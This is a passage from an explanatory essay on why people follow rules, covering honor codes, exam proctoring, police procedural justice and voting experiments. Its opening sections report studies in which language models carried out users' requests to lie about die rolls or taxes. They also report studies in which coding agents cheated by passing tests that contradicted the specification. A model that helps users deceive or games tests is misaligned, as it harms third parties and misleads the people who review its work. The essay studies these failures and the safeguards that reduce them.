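| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, with 801 people, those in the program groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first experiment.

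Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions reduce the moral cost of cheating, which is m in the inequality. Telling a program to report a six whenever the die shows a one is an explicit order to lie, while someone who turns a dial toward profit can get the machine to lie without telling it to. The 15% figure exaggerates the contrast a little, because participants counted as honest only if they turned a seven-position dial fully away from profit. But the main results held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead.

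Later experiments used language models. In one, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine agent. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the instructions for machines didn't ask for significantly more of it than those for humans.

The human and AI agents, however, behaved very differently. Across this task and a later one about taxes, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though they could earn a bonus by complying. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. A human agent's conscience is a safeguard that the person giving the orders doesn't control, but a model has a similar safeguard only if someone builds it in.

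The researchers then tried three prohibitions on the models. The most general was "Remember that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity." A more specific one described misreporting the roll as dishonest. The strictest was "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They placed each one either in the system prompt, which holds a company's standing instructions to the model, or at the end of the user's instructions.

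The strict message at the end of the user's instructions worked best. It was the only one of the six combinations under which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 complied less than half the time, while GPT-4, the oldest model, responded well to all six. In the tax experiment, 695 people reported earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The equivalent message also worked best there. Without any prohibition, the models carried out about 60% of the requests to declare no income.

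Providers could easily put a general warning in every system prompt, but the prohibition that worked named the exact task, so someone would have to write a new one for each kind of misuse. Providers would also have to attach it to users' requests, because users who plan to cheat won't add it themselves.

The experiments show that people request much more cheating when they can be vague about it, and that the wording of a model's instructions can determine how much of that cheating the model carries out. They don't show that prohibiting models works better than prohibiting people, because only models were told not to cheat. Some participants might have obeyed an equally strict prohibition.

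### Newer models

These models are long out of date, and the closest later tests use different tasks. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a simulated chief executive orders AI agents to help cover up fraud and violent crime. In ten runs per model, GPT-5.2, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time, GLM 4.7 complied every time, and DeepSeek v3.2 refused once.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused every time, although it almost always complied when people asked it to lie about dice. Its refusals seem to depend on how serious the wrongdoing is, so a model that won't help conceal a violent crime may still write an essay that the rules forbid.

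Other researchers have tested whether coding agents cheat when no user has asked them to. Their results show how newer models respond to different kinds of rule, though they don't measure whether models help people misuse them. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents 20 tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass every test only by violating the specification. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, while two Claude models never did.

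Telling models that a human auditor would review every change had no reliable effect on cheating. But when Ozer and Nti added one sentence giving the specification priority over a contradictory test, the cheating stopped in all 280 attempts by seven models. The original instructions had made acceptance depend on passing every test, so the models may have cheated partly because they were confused about which instruction mattered more. *CheatBench* (2026) found that adding "Don't cheat!" or asking for the agent's own work discouraged cheating but didn't eliminate it.

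*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared 44 model versions on coding tasks and found that cheating rates varied widely. GPT-5.5 cheated in every attempt, and Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, cheated in 80%. Claude Opus 5, released a month later, cheated in 1.7%, and the three Claude 5.5 models never cheated.

Such large differences suggest that developers can do a lot to prevent bad behavior, which supports the case for design. They also mean that a user refused by one model can look for another that complies. In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who could choose an agent based on its past reports preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

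### The burden on legitimate users

Design measures affect everyone, including people who would never have broken the rule. Clarke notes the complaint, especially from the American right, that situational prevention punishes law-abiding people by infringing their freedom and privacy. For example, all passengers must have their baggage screened, though hardly any are hijackers.

A teacher with 200 students would need 50 hours to give each of them a 15-minute oral exam. Supervised exams are easier to run but can't replace a month-long research project. Refusals can have drawbacks too. If a model received 10,000 requests, ten of them malicious, safeguards that stopped 90% of the malicious requests and mistakenly blocked 1% of the rest would stop nine malicious requests and about 100 legitimate ones.

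This burden is small when the forbidden act has few honest uses. Hardly any honest person needs a model to misreport a die roll, so a strict prohibition barely affects honest users. But a request for an essay on *Hamlet* could come from a student who is cheating or from a teacher preparing a sample answer, and a model that refused both would be much less useful. It makes more sense for the school to replace the essay with an exam taken in person, which restricts only the students taking it.

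### Where the predictions differ

If deterrence explains compliance, misuse should fall when people start to think violators are more likely to get caught, even if the rule, the task and the penalty stay the same. Spot checks should reduce misuse as soon as people hear about them, even before anyone is caught, and misuse should rise again once people learn that the checks have stopped. Raising the penalty should reduce misuse less than raising the chance of detection by the same proportion.

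Making misuse difficult should work even on people who feel no guilt and expect no punishment. Whatever people think of the rule, misuse should fall when an obstacle is added and rise again if it is removed. If Clarke is right about displacement, other kinds of misuse should increase by much less than the blocked kind falls.

A supervised exam can't separate the two explanations, because a proctor both watches for phones and keeps them out of students' hands. A better experiment would give two randomly chosen groups the same online test. One group could open any website but would know that a teacher might review a recording of their screens. The other would use a browser that blocked chatbots and recorded nothing. Less cheating than in an unsupervised class would support deterrence in the first group and design in the second. Students in the second group could easily get around the browser,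 though, if they had a phone within reach.

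## Do honor codes and honesty pledges reduce cheating?

Students at American colleges with honor codes admit to less cheating than students elsewhere. In McCabe and Treviño's 1993 survey of more than 6,000 undergraduates at 31 colleges, nearly three-quarters admitted to at least one of 12 kinds of cheating. Fendler, Yates and Godbey report in *Proof that a simple positive approach can reduce student cheating* that students at colleges with codes admitted to less than half as much cheating as the others.

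A gap that large could appear even if honor codes did nothing. Suppose 20% of conscientious students cheat and 80% of other students do, whichever college they attend. If 80% of the students at a college with a code are conscientious, 32% of its students will cheat. If only 20% of the students at a college without a code are conscientious, 68% will cheat. The first college has less than half as much cheating even though its code hasn't changed anybody's behavior.

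Researchers call this a selection effect. Real colleges probably differ less than these two, but applicants who dislike cheating may well prefer a college with a code. A code may also be easier to adopt and keep at a college where students already trust one another.

The survey answers are also hard to interpret. Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues (2015) point out in *Deterring Cheating in Online Environments* that an honor code might reduce cheating or might only make students less willing to admit it. A student who has signed a pledge has more reason to be ashamed of cheating. Fendler and colleagues also cite two surveys that found no difference between students with and without codes.

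### Signing a declaration before an exam

To learn whether an honor code changes behavior, researchers need to assign it at random and detect cheating without relying on students' own reports. Randomly assigning honor codes to entire colleges is difficult, so most experiments test one part of a code, usually the pledge that students sign before an exam.

In *Detecting and Preventing Cheating in Exams*, Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke (2024) compared the multiple-choice answers of undergraduates who sat next to each other with those of students who sat apart, because copying makes neighbors' answers more alike. Under the usual supervision, at least 7.7% of neighboring pairs had copied, and pairs of weaker students did so more often.

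In a field experiment, close monitoring eliminated copying among students, but asking them to sign a declaration doubled it compared with the control group. The declaration was an ordinary promise not to use unauthorized materials or give or receive unauthorized help.

Further experiments suggest that cheating increased because the declaration weakened students' belief that their classmates were honest. Being asked to sign may make students who had never thought of cheating as common wonder why the university needs a signature. An earlier draft, *Does Commitment to a No-Cheating Rule Affect Academic Cheating?* (2019), found that the increase came from students of below-average ability and suggested that some students reacted against being told what to do.

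The same economists tested pledges in a simpler setting, but their initial finding did not hold up. *Content Matters* (2019) reported that a pledge made people more truthful if it was worded in moral terms and less truthful if it was neutral and threatened punishment, which would have explained why some pledges backfire. After referees questioned the design and sample size, the economists reworked the experiment, registered their plans in advance and recruited almost 700 people with a fourth colleague, Simeon Schudy.

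*Commitment requests do not affect truth-telling in laboratory and online experiments* (Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people lie less after making a commitment. In the laboratory, participants watched a computer draw a number from one to six and then reported it, earning five euros if they reported a five and nothing otherwise. Before reporting, some signed a statement acknowledging "the principles of ethically sound behavior." Others promised to follow the rules and read that violators could be excluded from future experiments. The rest signed nothing. About 32% cheated, whether or not they had signed, and the results were the same online.

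Fendler and colleagues got a more encouraging result from 203 students who took the same finance final, split between two rooms. In one room, the answer sheet included the university's honor code and a space to sign it, and every student there signed. The teacher hadn't mentioned the code all semester.

The exam was designed to expose copying. Neighbors received versions that looked identical but contained different numbers, so the right answer for one student was wrong for the next. With five answer choices, an honest student's wrong answers should match a neighbor's about 20% of the time. If a student gets ten questions wrong, six or more of those answers would match the neighbor's by luck only about six times in 1,000, so that many matches suggests copying.

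The match rate was 28.8% in the room where students signed and 31.1% in the room where they didn't, so students in both rooms copied a good deal. By the strictest standard of proof, 10 of 102 students had probably copied in the room with signatures, compared with 22 of 101 in the other. But each condition had only one room, so any other difference between the rooms, such as how many friends sat together, could have caused the gap. Fendler and colleagues also acknowledge that an unexpected request for a signature may have frightened students.

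### Reminders and warnings

A reminder asks for less than a pledge, since students only have to read it. At a university in eastern China, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2023) randomly distributed quiz booklets with different reminders to second-year psychology students, who took the quiz without supervision. The researchers detected cheating from correct answers to certain target questions. EdCentral, which summarizes education research, gives these results:

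| Experiment | What the booklet contained | Students | Share who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No reminder | 82 | 54.2% |
| First | The honesty policy, without consequences | 85 | 31.8% |
| First | Two real cases of students who were punished | 93 | 22.6% |
| Second | The consequences of cheating | 128 | 26.6% |
| Second | Consequences and a statement that this was a "trust exam" | 125 | 24.0% |
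| Second | Consequences, the trust statement and the policy | 129 | 17.1% |
| Second | Consequences, the trust statement and real cases | 128 | 15.6% |

The first experiment is good evidence for clear rules. Cheating was 22 percentage points lower when students were reminded of the policy without any threat, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Some students may still have taken the reminder as a sign that someone would be checking. Cheating was another nine points lower among students told about real cases, including one in which a student was denied a degree, but chance could account for that further difference.

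Every booklet in the second experiment described the consequences of cheating, so the experiment can't show how well a rule works without threats. Telling students they were trusted made little difference.

The same group ran another trial in supervised exams, where a few printed lines of reminders reduced cheating from 68% to 55%, according to OISE (2023), the education institute at the University of Toronto where one of the researchers works. That is a useful reduction for such a small change, but more than half of the students still cheated.

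Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues compared honesty pledges with warnings in a free online algorithms course that Microsoft Research India offered to engineering students. The best performers on the final exam would get an internship interview, and the rules prohibited outside help. The researchers randomly assigned students to see no extra message, type out a promise to follow the rules, or type out a warning about penalties such as losing their course account.

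They checked a written answer for plagiarism and set up a decoy website. Anyone who searched for the text of a question would find the site, which had a button offering to reveal the answer. The button never worked, but the site recorded which students visited during the exam.

| Online exam | No message | Honor code | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2014 (404 students) | 34% cheated | 25% | 15% |
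| February 2015 (199 students) | 26% | 26% | 13% |

The warning roughly halved cheating both times, although the February result could more easily be due to chance because that exam was smaller. The honor code had no statistically significant effect. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues found the same pattern among 2,378 people doing a survey on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The warning in that survey mentioned losing payment and being blocked from future work.

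The honor code may still have reduced cheating. Each August group had only about 130 students, and a rough calculation shows that the data fit anything from no effect to a reduction of about 20 points. The August difference between the honor code and the warning was also not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

In another experiment, an honor-code reminder reduced cheating about as much as a warning did. Bing and colleagues (2012), whose results Fendler and colleagues summarize, found cheating in nearly half of business students' homework assignments when students received no message. The share was about 25% with the reminder, about 25% with the warning and about 12% with both.

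Warnings can also make cheaters more careful, which makes it harder to measure how much warnings reduce cheating. Humbert and Lambin (2023), in *Distance Exams*, found that warnings reduced cheating in online exams but that some students' methods became more sophisticated. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues could not detect a student who opened the decoy site on a separate phone. If the warning led some students to use a phone instead, it prevented less cheating than the table suggests.

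*Do Academic Honesty Statements Work?* describes a randomized trial that used exam scores to detect cheating. Students who had to acknowledge an honesty statement scored about the same as those who didn't, so the researchers concluded that such statements are unlikely to be a reliable tool. But scores are a poor measure of cheating, because cheating doesn't always raise them. On the August exam in India, cheaters averaged 30% and honest students 40%. None of the plagiarized written answers was correct, and two students copied a passage about cowbirds from an ornithology journal, the top search result for a phrase in the question.

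### Exams without a supervisor

Honor codes usually come with unsupervised exams, on the theory that people live up to the trust placed in them. The evidence is contradictory, even within one research group's work.

*Effects of Trust and Threat Messaging on Academic Cheating* (Zhao et al., 2021) reports a study of 296 students in four university classes. One class took a supervised exam, and the other three took different kinds of unsupervised exam. Students cheated significantly more without supervision, and the researchers warned that it might be premature to use the trust approach in college classrooms.

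Three years later, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2024) reported the opposite in *Effectiveness of Unproctored vs. Teacher-Proctored Exams in Reducing Students’ Cheating*. They ran four preregistered field studies with more than 700 second-year students, this time randomly assigning students to supervised or unsupervised exams. All four studies found less cheating in the unsupervised exams. Cheating was as low as 7.9% without a supervisor, compared with 22.7% with one, according to King (2024), in *OISE co-led research challenges long-held assumptions about exam supervision and academic integrity*. Integrity reminders also reduced cheating in both kinds of exam.

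The later studies deserve more weight. The 2021 study had one class per condition, so its result could easily reflect a class that was weaker, friendlier or more used to cheating. The later studies largely avoid this problem by randomly assigning individual students.

Still, the 2024 result is hard to reconcile with the finding by Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke, who eliminated copying by watching students closely. The most likely reason is that "supervised" meant different things in the two studies. If more than a fifth of students cheat with a teacher in the room, the teacher does little to prevent cheating. Such a supervisor may signal distrust without making students afraid of getting caught, which would lower m in the inequality b > c + m + p·s while hardly raising p. Close monitoring raises p so much that a small loss of goodwill doesn't matter. This explanation is a guess, because no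 trial has compared all three levels of supervision on the same exam.

### Oaths outside the classroom

Much of the early enthusiasm for pledges came from psychology experiments that later failed to replicate. Mazar and colleagues (2008) reported that people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. Verschuere and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment on a large scale and could not confirm the effect.

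Shu and colleagues (2012) reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. Moving a signature line costs nothing, so the idea attracted governments and companies. The result did not replicate in 2020, as Cagala, Glogowsky and their co-authors recount in their laboratory paper. A year later, Simonsohn and colleagues presented evidence that cast doubt on the original data, which led to the paper's retraction. The British government's Behavioural Insights Team had already found hints that moving a declaration to the top of a tax-discount form might increase fraud.

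More careful experiments suggest that oaths work, but only a little on average. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, a series of experiments in several countries, found that an oath reduced the odds of dishonesty by about a fifth. If 40% of people would otherwise lie, that reduction would lower the share to about 35%. The effect was considerably smaller than earlier reviews had estimated, and in one of the experiments the oath increased dishonesty.

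*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* reports a small trial in which the share of dishonest messages in a laboratory game fell from 56% to 41% when participants could sign an oath to tell the truth. The overall drop was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

The largest test is Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. A group of 44 researchers proposed and selected 21 oaths, and 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played an online game in which they could earn more by evading tax. Ten of the oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points compared with no oath, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no significant benefit.

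Wording therefore matters, but the experts and a group of laypeople both failed to predict the most effective oaths, though the experts came closer. A teacher who writes a pledge for a syllabus has no good way of knowing whether it will work. The participants were also playing a game for small sums on Prolific, a research platform, so the results may not carry over to a student who is about to fail a course.

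A message may not need to mention honesty to reduce cheating. In *Can Theory-Informed Message Framing Drive Honest and Motivated Performance* (February 2026), Mukherjee, Rohles and colleagues gave 1,232 people a timed online anagram task with rewards for correct answers. Most participants first saw one of 45 messages based on four psychological theories, and the rest saw no message. One of the messages began, "It's up to you how you tackle these challenges."

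Without a message, 33% of people cheated on every item, 14% cheated on some, and 53% never cheated. With a message, those shares were 19%, 18% and 63%, so part of the improvement was a move from constant to occasional cheating.

Messages based on different theories had nearly identical effects. But fewer than 30 people on average saw each message, so differences between individual messages would have been hard to detect. Because the comparison group saw no message, any short, friendly text might have worked as well. Either way, the result counts against the idea that people behave honestly only when someone threatens them.

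### Why the results disagree

Some of the conflict disappears when threats are separated from promises. Researchers often use "honor code reminder" for messages that describe punishments, as Zhao and colleagues did when they told students about a classmate's lost degree. If cheating falls after such a message, deterrence may be the reason. But threats don't always work. The laboratory pledge that mentioned exclusion from future experiments had no effect, perhaps because participants earned whatever they reported and had little reason to expect a penalty.

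Without threats, the results range from a large benefit in the Chinese quiz to a doubling of copying in the exam run by Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke, possibly because students learn different things from the same request. Asking for a signature suggests to students who assume their classmates are honest that some of them aren't. When half the class cheats, everyone already knows, and a reminder may be the first sign in a while that the teacher minds. This explanation fits both results, but it is easy to invent such explanations after the fact.

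Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues cite a review of 63 experiments on honesty, which concluded that some people always cheat, some never do, and the rest respond to monitoring and to how bad they feel about lying. A pledge can only affect the third group, so it will look useless where few people belong to it.

The biggest limitation of the pledge experiments is that they don't test peer culture, which students absorb over months or years of living with a college's code. Fendler and colleagues' students first saw their university's code on the exam itself. Failed pledge experiments therefore don't refute the theory of peer culture, but they do suggest that a university can't get the benefits of an honor code by pasting a paragraph into every syllabus. The same is probably true of a box that users must tick before they open a chatbot.

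### Princeton and Stanford

Princeton and Stanford have had the kind of community the experiments lack. Both had long let students take exams unsupervised, but changed this in spring 2026.

Princeton's Honor Code, which dates from 1893, requires students to write on each exam, "I pledge my honor that I have not violated the Honor Code," and to report suspected violations to a student-run Honor Committee. The faculty took the duty to report to mean that teachers should not supervise exams. Princeton therefore always relied, in principle, on students to monitor one another as well as on their consciences.

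By 2026 that arrangement had broken down, according to memos that two Princeton deans sent to the faculty (Jarrett and Gordin, 2026, *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations*). Generative AI had made cheating in an exam much easier. It had also made cheating much harder for classmates to notice than older methods were, because a student can consult a chatbot on a small device.

According to the memo, students who did notice cheating were often afraid that reporting it would lead to shaming by their peers or doxxing, the publication of their personal details online. Many reports to the Honor Committee were anonymous, so the committee struggled to follow them up even when much of the campus was talking about a case. Meanwhile, teachers had moved many take-home exams into the classroom because of AI, so more exams relied on a system that students no longer enforced.

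Surveys of seniors support this account. In 2025, 44.6% knew of violations they had not reported, according to daily.dev's summary of a student newspaper article. About 30% admitted to cheating, according to Entrepreneur's *Princeton University Had This Rule for 133 Years*.

The faculty voted on May 11, with one vote against, to have teaching staff supervise all in-class exams from July 1. The Honor Code did not change. Students still write the pledge, and the Honor Committee still hears cases. Proctors act as witnesses who report what they see and don't interfere during the exam.

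Much of the demand for Princeton's return to proctored exams came from students who felt they could no longer enforce the honor code, according to Kim Lane Scheppele, a Princeton sociologist quoted by AACRAO, an association of college registrars. Current and former student chairs of the Honor Committee endorsed the change. *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* (Bonette, 2026) reports that in a student government survey of 806 undergraduates, 50.1% favored proctoring and 44.9% opposed it. Many opponents thought the code should rest on mutual trust.

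Stanford students wrote the university's Honor Code in 1921. Under the code, students were to hold one another accountable and teachers were to refrain from "unusual or unreasonable precautions." In 2023, the undergraduate senate rejected a revision of the code because it would have allowed a study of proctoring. One representative said that faculty should trust students (Stanford University, 2023).

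Stanford began a proctoring pilot anyway in the spring of 2024, after further talks, with seven courses. Two years later the undergraduate senate and the graduate student council approved proctoring, and the Faculty Senate approved it unanimously on April 23, 2026. Stanford allows teachers to supervise in-person exams but doesn't require it. Its Honor Code remains in force, with amendments.

Peer reporting at Stanford had failed well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Students reported two of the 136 violations in the 2018–19 academic year and none of the 393 in 2020–21, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to begin exam proctoring following pilot program* (2026). Brian Conrad, a mathematician who worked on the reform, told the newspaper that the system of students reporting each other "had been broken here for a long time." He thought ChatGPT mattered mainly because it made the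 existing problem obvious enough for student politicians to act.

Some students wanted to report cheating but couldn't. Jennifer Schwartz Poehlmann, a chemistry lecturer who helped lead the pilot, said students came to her upset after exams because they had seen someone cheat. In a large class, they often didn't know the person's name or were uncomfortable being a witness. In Stanford University's *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026), she describes an "unsustainable moral burden" on students who must either cheat to keep up or turn in their peers.

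These votes are limited evidence about cheating because neither university measured how much took place. Princeton's memo refers to a perception that cheating had become widespread, and Stanford's report on its pilot describes what teachers and students thought of proctoring. Stanford's violation counts can't substitute for that measurement, because they include only detected cases and because the pandemic had moved most teaching online by 2020–21.

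The votes show that people bound by a rule may want more enforcement. At both universities, elected student representatives supported supervision, partly because the alternative was to police their friends. Letting people help write the rules may therefore not make the rules gentler. A jointly written code can also lose its main safeguard, even if its text stays the same, when people can no longer see violations or become too afraid to report them.

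### A trial that could settle the matter

In *Messaging to Support Academic Integrity*, Brovold (2021) registered a plan to randomly assign 5,362 students at the University of California, San Diego, to six combinations of messages, including enforcement statistics, stories from punished students and information about classmates' views on cheating. The registry entry lists no results.

The plan was weak in any case because its only main outcome was the number of students formally reported for misconduct. If teachers reported 1% of students, each group of about 893 would produce about nine reports. A message that halved cheating would reduce that to four or five, a difference that chance could easily produce. Students in different groups also shared classes and could tell each other about the messages.

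A better trial would assign whole classes to one of four conditions: no message, a pledge without a threat, a warning without a pledge, or close supervision. Every class would take exams with alternating versions, like those of Fendler and colleagues, so that copying could be detected. To detect chatbot use, teachers could give a short, strictly supervised test on the same material a week later. Students who had relied on a chatbot should do much worse on the second test. The researchers would also ask students to estimate how many classmates had cheated and how likely cheaters were to get caught.

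Such a trial would have to be large. To detect a fall in cheating from 10% to 5%, researchers would need about 430 students in each group if they assigned students individually. But classmates influence one another, so 50 students in one class provide less information than 50 from different classes. If the correlation between classmates is 0.05, which is plausible, each group would need about 1,500 students, or 30 classes of 50. The full trial would take 120 classes, compared with four in the 2021 study in China.

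Even this would test only pledges. To test a real honor code, researchers would have to recruit colleges that wanted to adopt one and randomly assign some to start at once and others to wait three years. The colleges that started would set up student hearings and ask students to report violations, and all of the colleges would measure cheating in the same way throughout. If cheating fell at the colleges with new codes while students' estimates of the risk of getting caught stayed the same, the peer culture that McCabe and Treviño described would be the best explanation. If it fell only where students reported one another, the honor code would look more like proctoring by students.

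## What compliance research says about legitimacy, participation and sanctions

People who see a rule as legitimate tend to break it less often, but researchers disagree about why. The belief may lead them to follow the rule, or people who rarely break rules may think better of rule-makers. If legitimacy causes compliance, a university can reduce AI misuse by explaining its rules and holding fairer hearings. Otherwise, fairer hearings may still be right, but they won't change how many students misuse AI.

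### Fair treatment by the police

Most of the research is about policing, and most of it tests Tyler's theory that fair treatment leads people to see an authority as legitimate and therefore obey it. Tyler (2015) argued that legitimacy shapes compliance and cooperation "as well as or better than concerns about the risk of punishment."

Nagin, the criminologist who reviewed the evidence on deterrence, and Cody Telep challenged this in a 2017 essay. They thought researchers had shown that fair treatment, legitimacy and compliance go together, but not that one causes another. After reviewing newer studies in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), they still saw "a lack of evidence that these associations reflect a causal connection."

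Trinkner (2019) explains that the causation could run backward. People who already respect the police may judge an officer's behavior more kindly, and people who obey the law may come to think well of both the law and the police. Similarly, a student who never uses chatbots has no reason to fear the misconduct office and may easily believe it is fair.

Tyler largely agreed that there were too few experiments, so the two sides accept the same correlations and disagree mainly about how much to trust them. Some experimental evidence favors Tyler. Posch used a randomized trial of Scottish police and several online experiments with British and American participants, and concluded that procedural justice is central to how contact with the police affects people's views. But online experiments can measure views more easily than obedience.

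Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, tested the theory in a randomized field trial. They chose 120 high-crime residential blocks, 40 each in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and randomly assigned half of them to officers trained in procedural justice. They matched 28 officers in pairs and randomly picked one from each pair for the procedural justice training, a 40-hour course that included role-playing. The other officers received half a day of training in patrol tactics. The trial ran for nine months in each city.

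Observers who didn't know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts. They found that the trained officers listened more, behaved more neutrally and were disrespectful much less often. The trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests. Recorded crime on their blocks fell by 14% relative to the other blocks, and residents were less likely to think the police harassed people or used too much force.

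But residents of those blocks did not see the police as more legitimate. Weisburd and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't support Tyler's theory that fair treatment leads people to obey by making authority seem more legitimate to them. One possible reason is that untrained officers still did roughly 40 to 50% of the policing on the same blocks, so residents may have based their opinions on a mixture of good and bad encounters.

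The fall in crime is also less certain than it looks. A crime enters these records when an officer writes a report, so officers who make fewer arrests may also record fewer crimes. The researchers reply that the effect was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers already made few arrests. But residents' calls to report crime fell by only 9%, which could be due to chance.

Crime did not rise even though arrests fell sharply, which may be the most useful result for someone who writes AI rules. A university that handles suspected AI use respectfully and punishes fewer people wouldn't necessarily see more of it. But the police stayed on those blocks throughout, so the trial can't show what happens when nobody is watching.

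### Separating a rule from the vote for it

Participation raises a similar problem, because a selection effect can look like an effect of voting. A class that votes to ban chatbots and then obeys the ban may simply have been full of students who dislike chatbots. Randomly assigning students to classes doesn't solve this, because some classes will still contain more of these students than others, and those classes will pass the ban.

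Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, found a way around this. They had 276 Brown University undergraduates play a game on computers in groups of four. In each round, a student was paired with another member of the group and both chose whether to cooperate. The points, worth two cents each, were as follows:

| A player who… | …if the partner cooperates | …if the partner defects |
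|---|---|---|
| cooperates | gets 50 | gets 10 |
| defects, without a fine | gets 60 | gets 40 |
| defects, with a fine | gets 48 | gets 40 |

Without the fine, defecting always pays better, although both players would earn more if both cooperated than if both defected. The fine applies only to someone who defects against a cooperating partner. With the fine, cooperating is the better choice only for a player who is at least about 94% sure that the partner will cooperate.

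After ten rounds without a fine, every student voted on whether to introduce one. The computer then decided at random whether to count each group's votes. If it did, the majority won; otherwise, the computer chose at random whether the group would have a fine. Students learned whether they had a fine and whether their votes or the computer had decided, and then played ten more rounds.

Because everyone voted, the researchers could compare students who had voted the same way and now faced the same rule. The only difference was whether their group had chosen the rule. These are the shares who cooperated in the first round after the vote:

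| | Had voted for the fine | Had voted against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine, chosen by the group | 82% | 41% |
| Fine, imposed by the computer | 58% | 42% |
| No fine, chosen by the group | 24% | 15% |
| No fine, imposed by the computer | 24% | 4% |

Among students who wanted the fine, cooperation was 24 percentage points higher when the group had chosen it. The group's choice made no difference at first to students who had voted against the fine, but some of them cooperated more a few rounds later, partly because they kept meeting cooperative partners.

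The fine itself still raised cooperation more than having chosen it did. Cooperation was about 55 points higher in groups that voted for the fine than in groups that voted it down. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of that gap to the fine, about a quarter to having chosen it, and the rest to differences between the people in the two sets of groups.

People whose group has just voted for a fine also learn that other members wanted it, and may expect them to cooperate. To test the effect of this information, the researchers ran more sessions with 148 new students, in which the computer usually imposed the fine but first told some groups that at least two members had voted for it. Among students who had voted for the fine and received that message, 62.5% cooperated, still well below 82%. By this estimate, the information explains only about a fifth of the effect. The comparison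 is imperfect because the new sessions took place three years after the old ones.

### Where voting makes little difference

*The Democracy Effect* (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, 2019) presents a simpler method that doesn't require a comparison group to vote. It corrects for the overrepresentation of a rule's supporters in groups that adopt it. In the earlier experiment, about 80% of supporters and 40% of opponents cooperated when their group had chosen the fine. Supporters made up 75% of those groups, so 70% of their members cooperated. If supporters had made up 53%, their share of all voters, cooperation would have been about 61%, compared with 48% when the computer imposed the fine. That leaves an effect of 13 percentage points, instead of the 22 that a direct comparison suggests.

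They then tried the method on a different task and found no effect. At the University of York, 216 students in groups of three spent 20 minutes adding up numbers and could browse the internet whenever they liked. Some groups voted on whether to receive a flat £8 or 25 pence per correct answer, while a computer chose for the others. Students paid per correct answer solved about 45 problems if their group had voted for that scheme and 41 if the computer had chosen it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the correction, the vote would have appeared to improve performance significantly.

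One explanation is that the students in York had no reason to care what others in their group did, because each was paid only for their own answers. In the game at Brown, cooperation was worthwhile only if others cooperated too. AI rules can resemble either situation. A student taking a course graded on a curve loses out by obeying a ban that classmates ignore, so a vote that shows support for the ban could reassure them. An employee who drafts emails with a forbidden chatbot mostly doesn't affect what colleagues earn.

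Unlike in the Brown game, people can still gain by breaking many AI rules even if everyone else obeys. Gallier (2017), in *Democracy and Compliance in Public Goods Games*, tested such a rule with 402 participants in Mannheim, Germany. Each member of a group of three received 20 units of play money per round and could keep them or put them in a common pot. Every unit in the pot paid half a unit to each member, so the group gained from contributions while the contributor lost. The proposed rule required members to contribute all 20 units, with a fine of 4 units for those who didn't. A selfish player would ignore it, since contributing everything costs a net 10 units, more than the fine.

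In Gallier's experiment, a computer also overrode some votes at random. In the next round, people contributed an average of 16.1 units if their group had passed the rule and 7.9 if their group had rejected it. When the computer decided without revealing the vote, people contributed 15.0 units with the rule and 8.9 without it, so most of the difference came from the rule itself. After accounting for who had voted for the rule and what the vote revealed, Gallier found no significant overall effect of having chosen it.

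In one experiment, a clear instruction with a penalty too small to deter anyone raised contributions by about 70%, even though a computer had imposed the rule at random. This is encouraging for anyone who has to write a rule without consulting people, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the small fine.

Gallier also reports that people who had opposed the rule complied more when their group had passed it than when the computer imposed it after showing them that the majority was in favor. They contributed 14.7 units in the first case and 2.0 in the second, but the second figure comes from only four people. Opponents who knew nothing about the vote when the computer imposed the rule contributed 9.8 units.

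Markussen and Tyran's (2023) review of the field, *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, lists about two dozen papers that found more cooperation under chosen rules and 16 with mixed, insignificant or negative results. Some of the negative results concern minorities who lost the vote. Markussen and Tyran conclude that the benefit is too inconsistent to count as an established fact.

Culture may explain part of the disagreement. A rule much like Gallier's worked better in Switzerland when people voted for it, but when other researchers repeated the experiment in China, people cooperated more under an imposed rule. Yet in an experiment in Uganda, elected monitors got more cooperation than randomly chosen ones, so the benefit is not confined to rich democracies. Markussen and Tyran also think that votes work better when people can talk beforehand and when groups are small. In one experiment, the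 effect was much stronger in groups of two or four than in groups of ten, perhaps because one vote reveals more about the other members of a small group.

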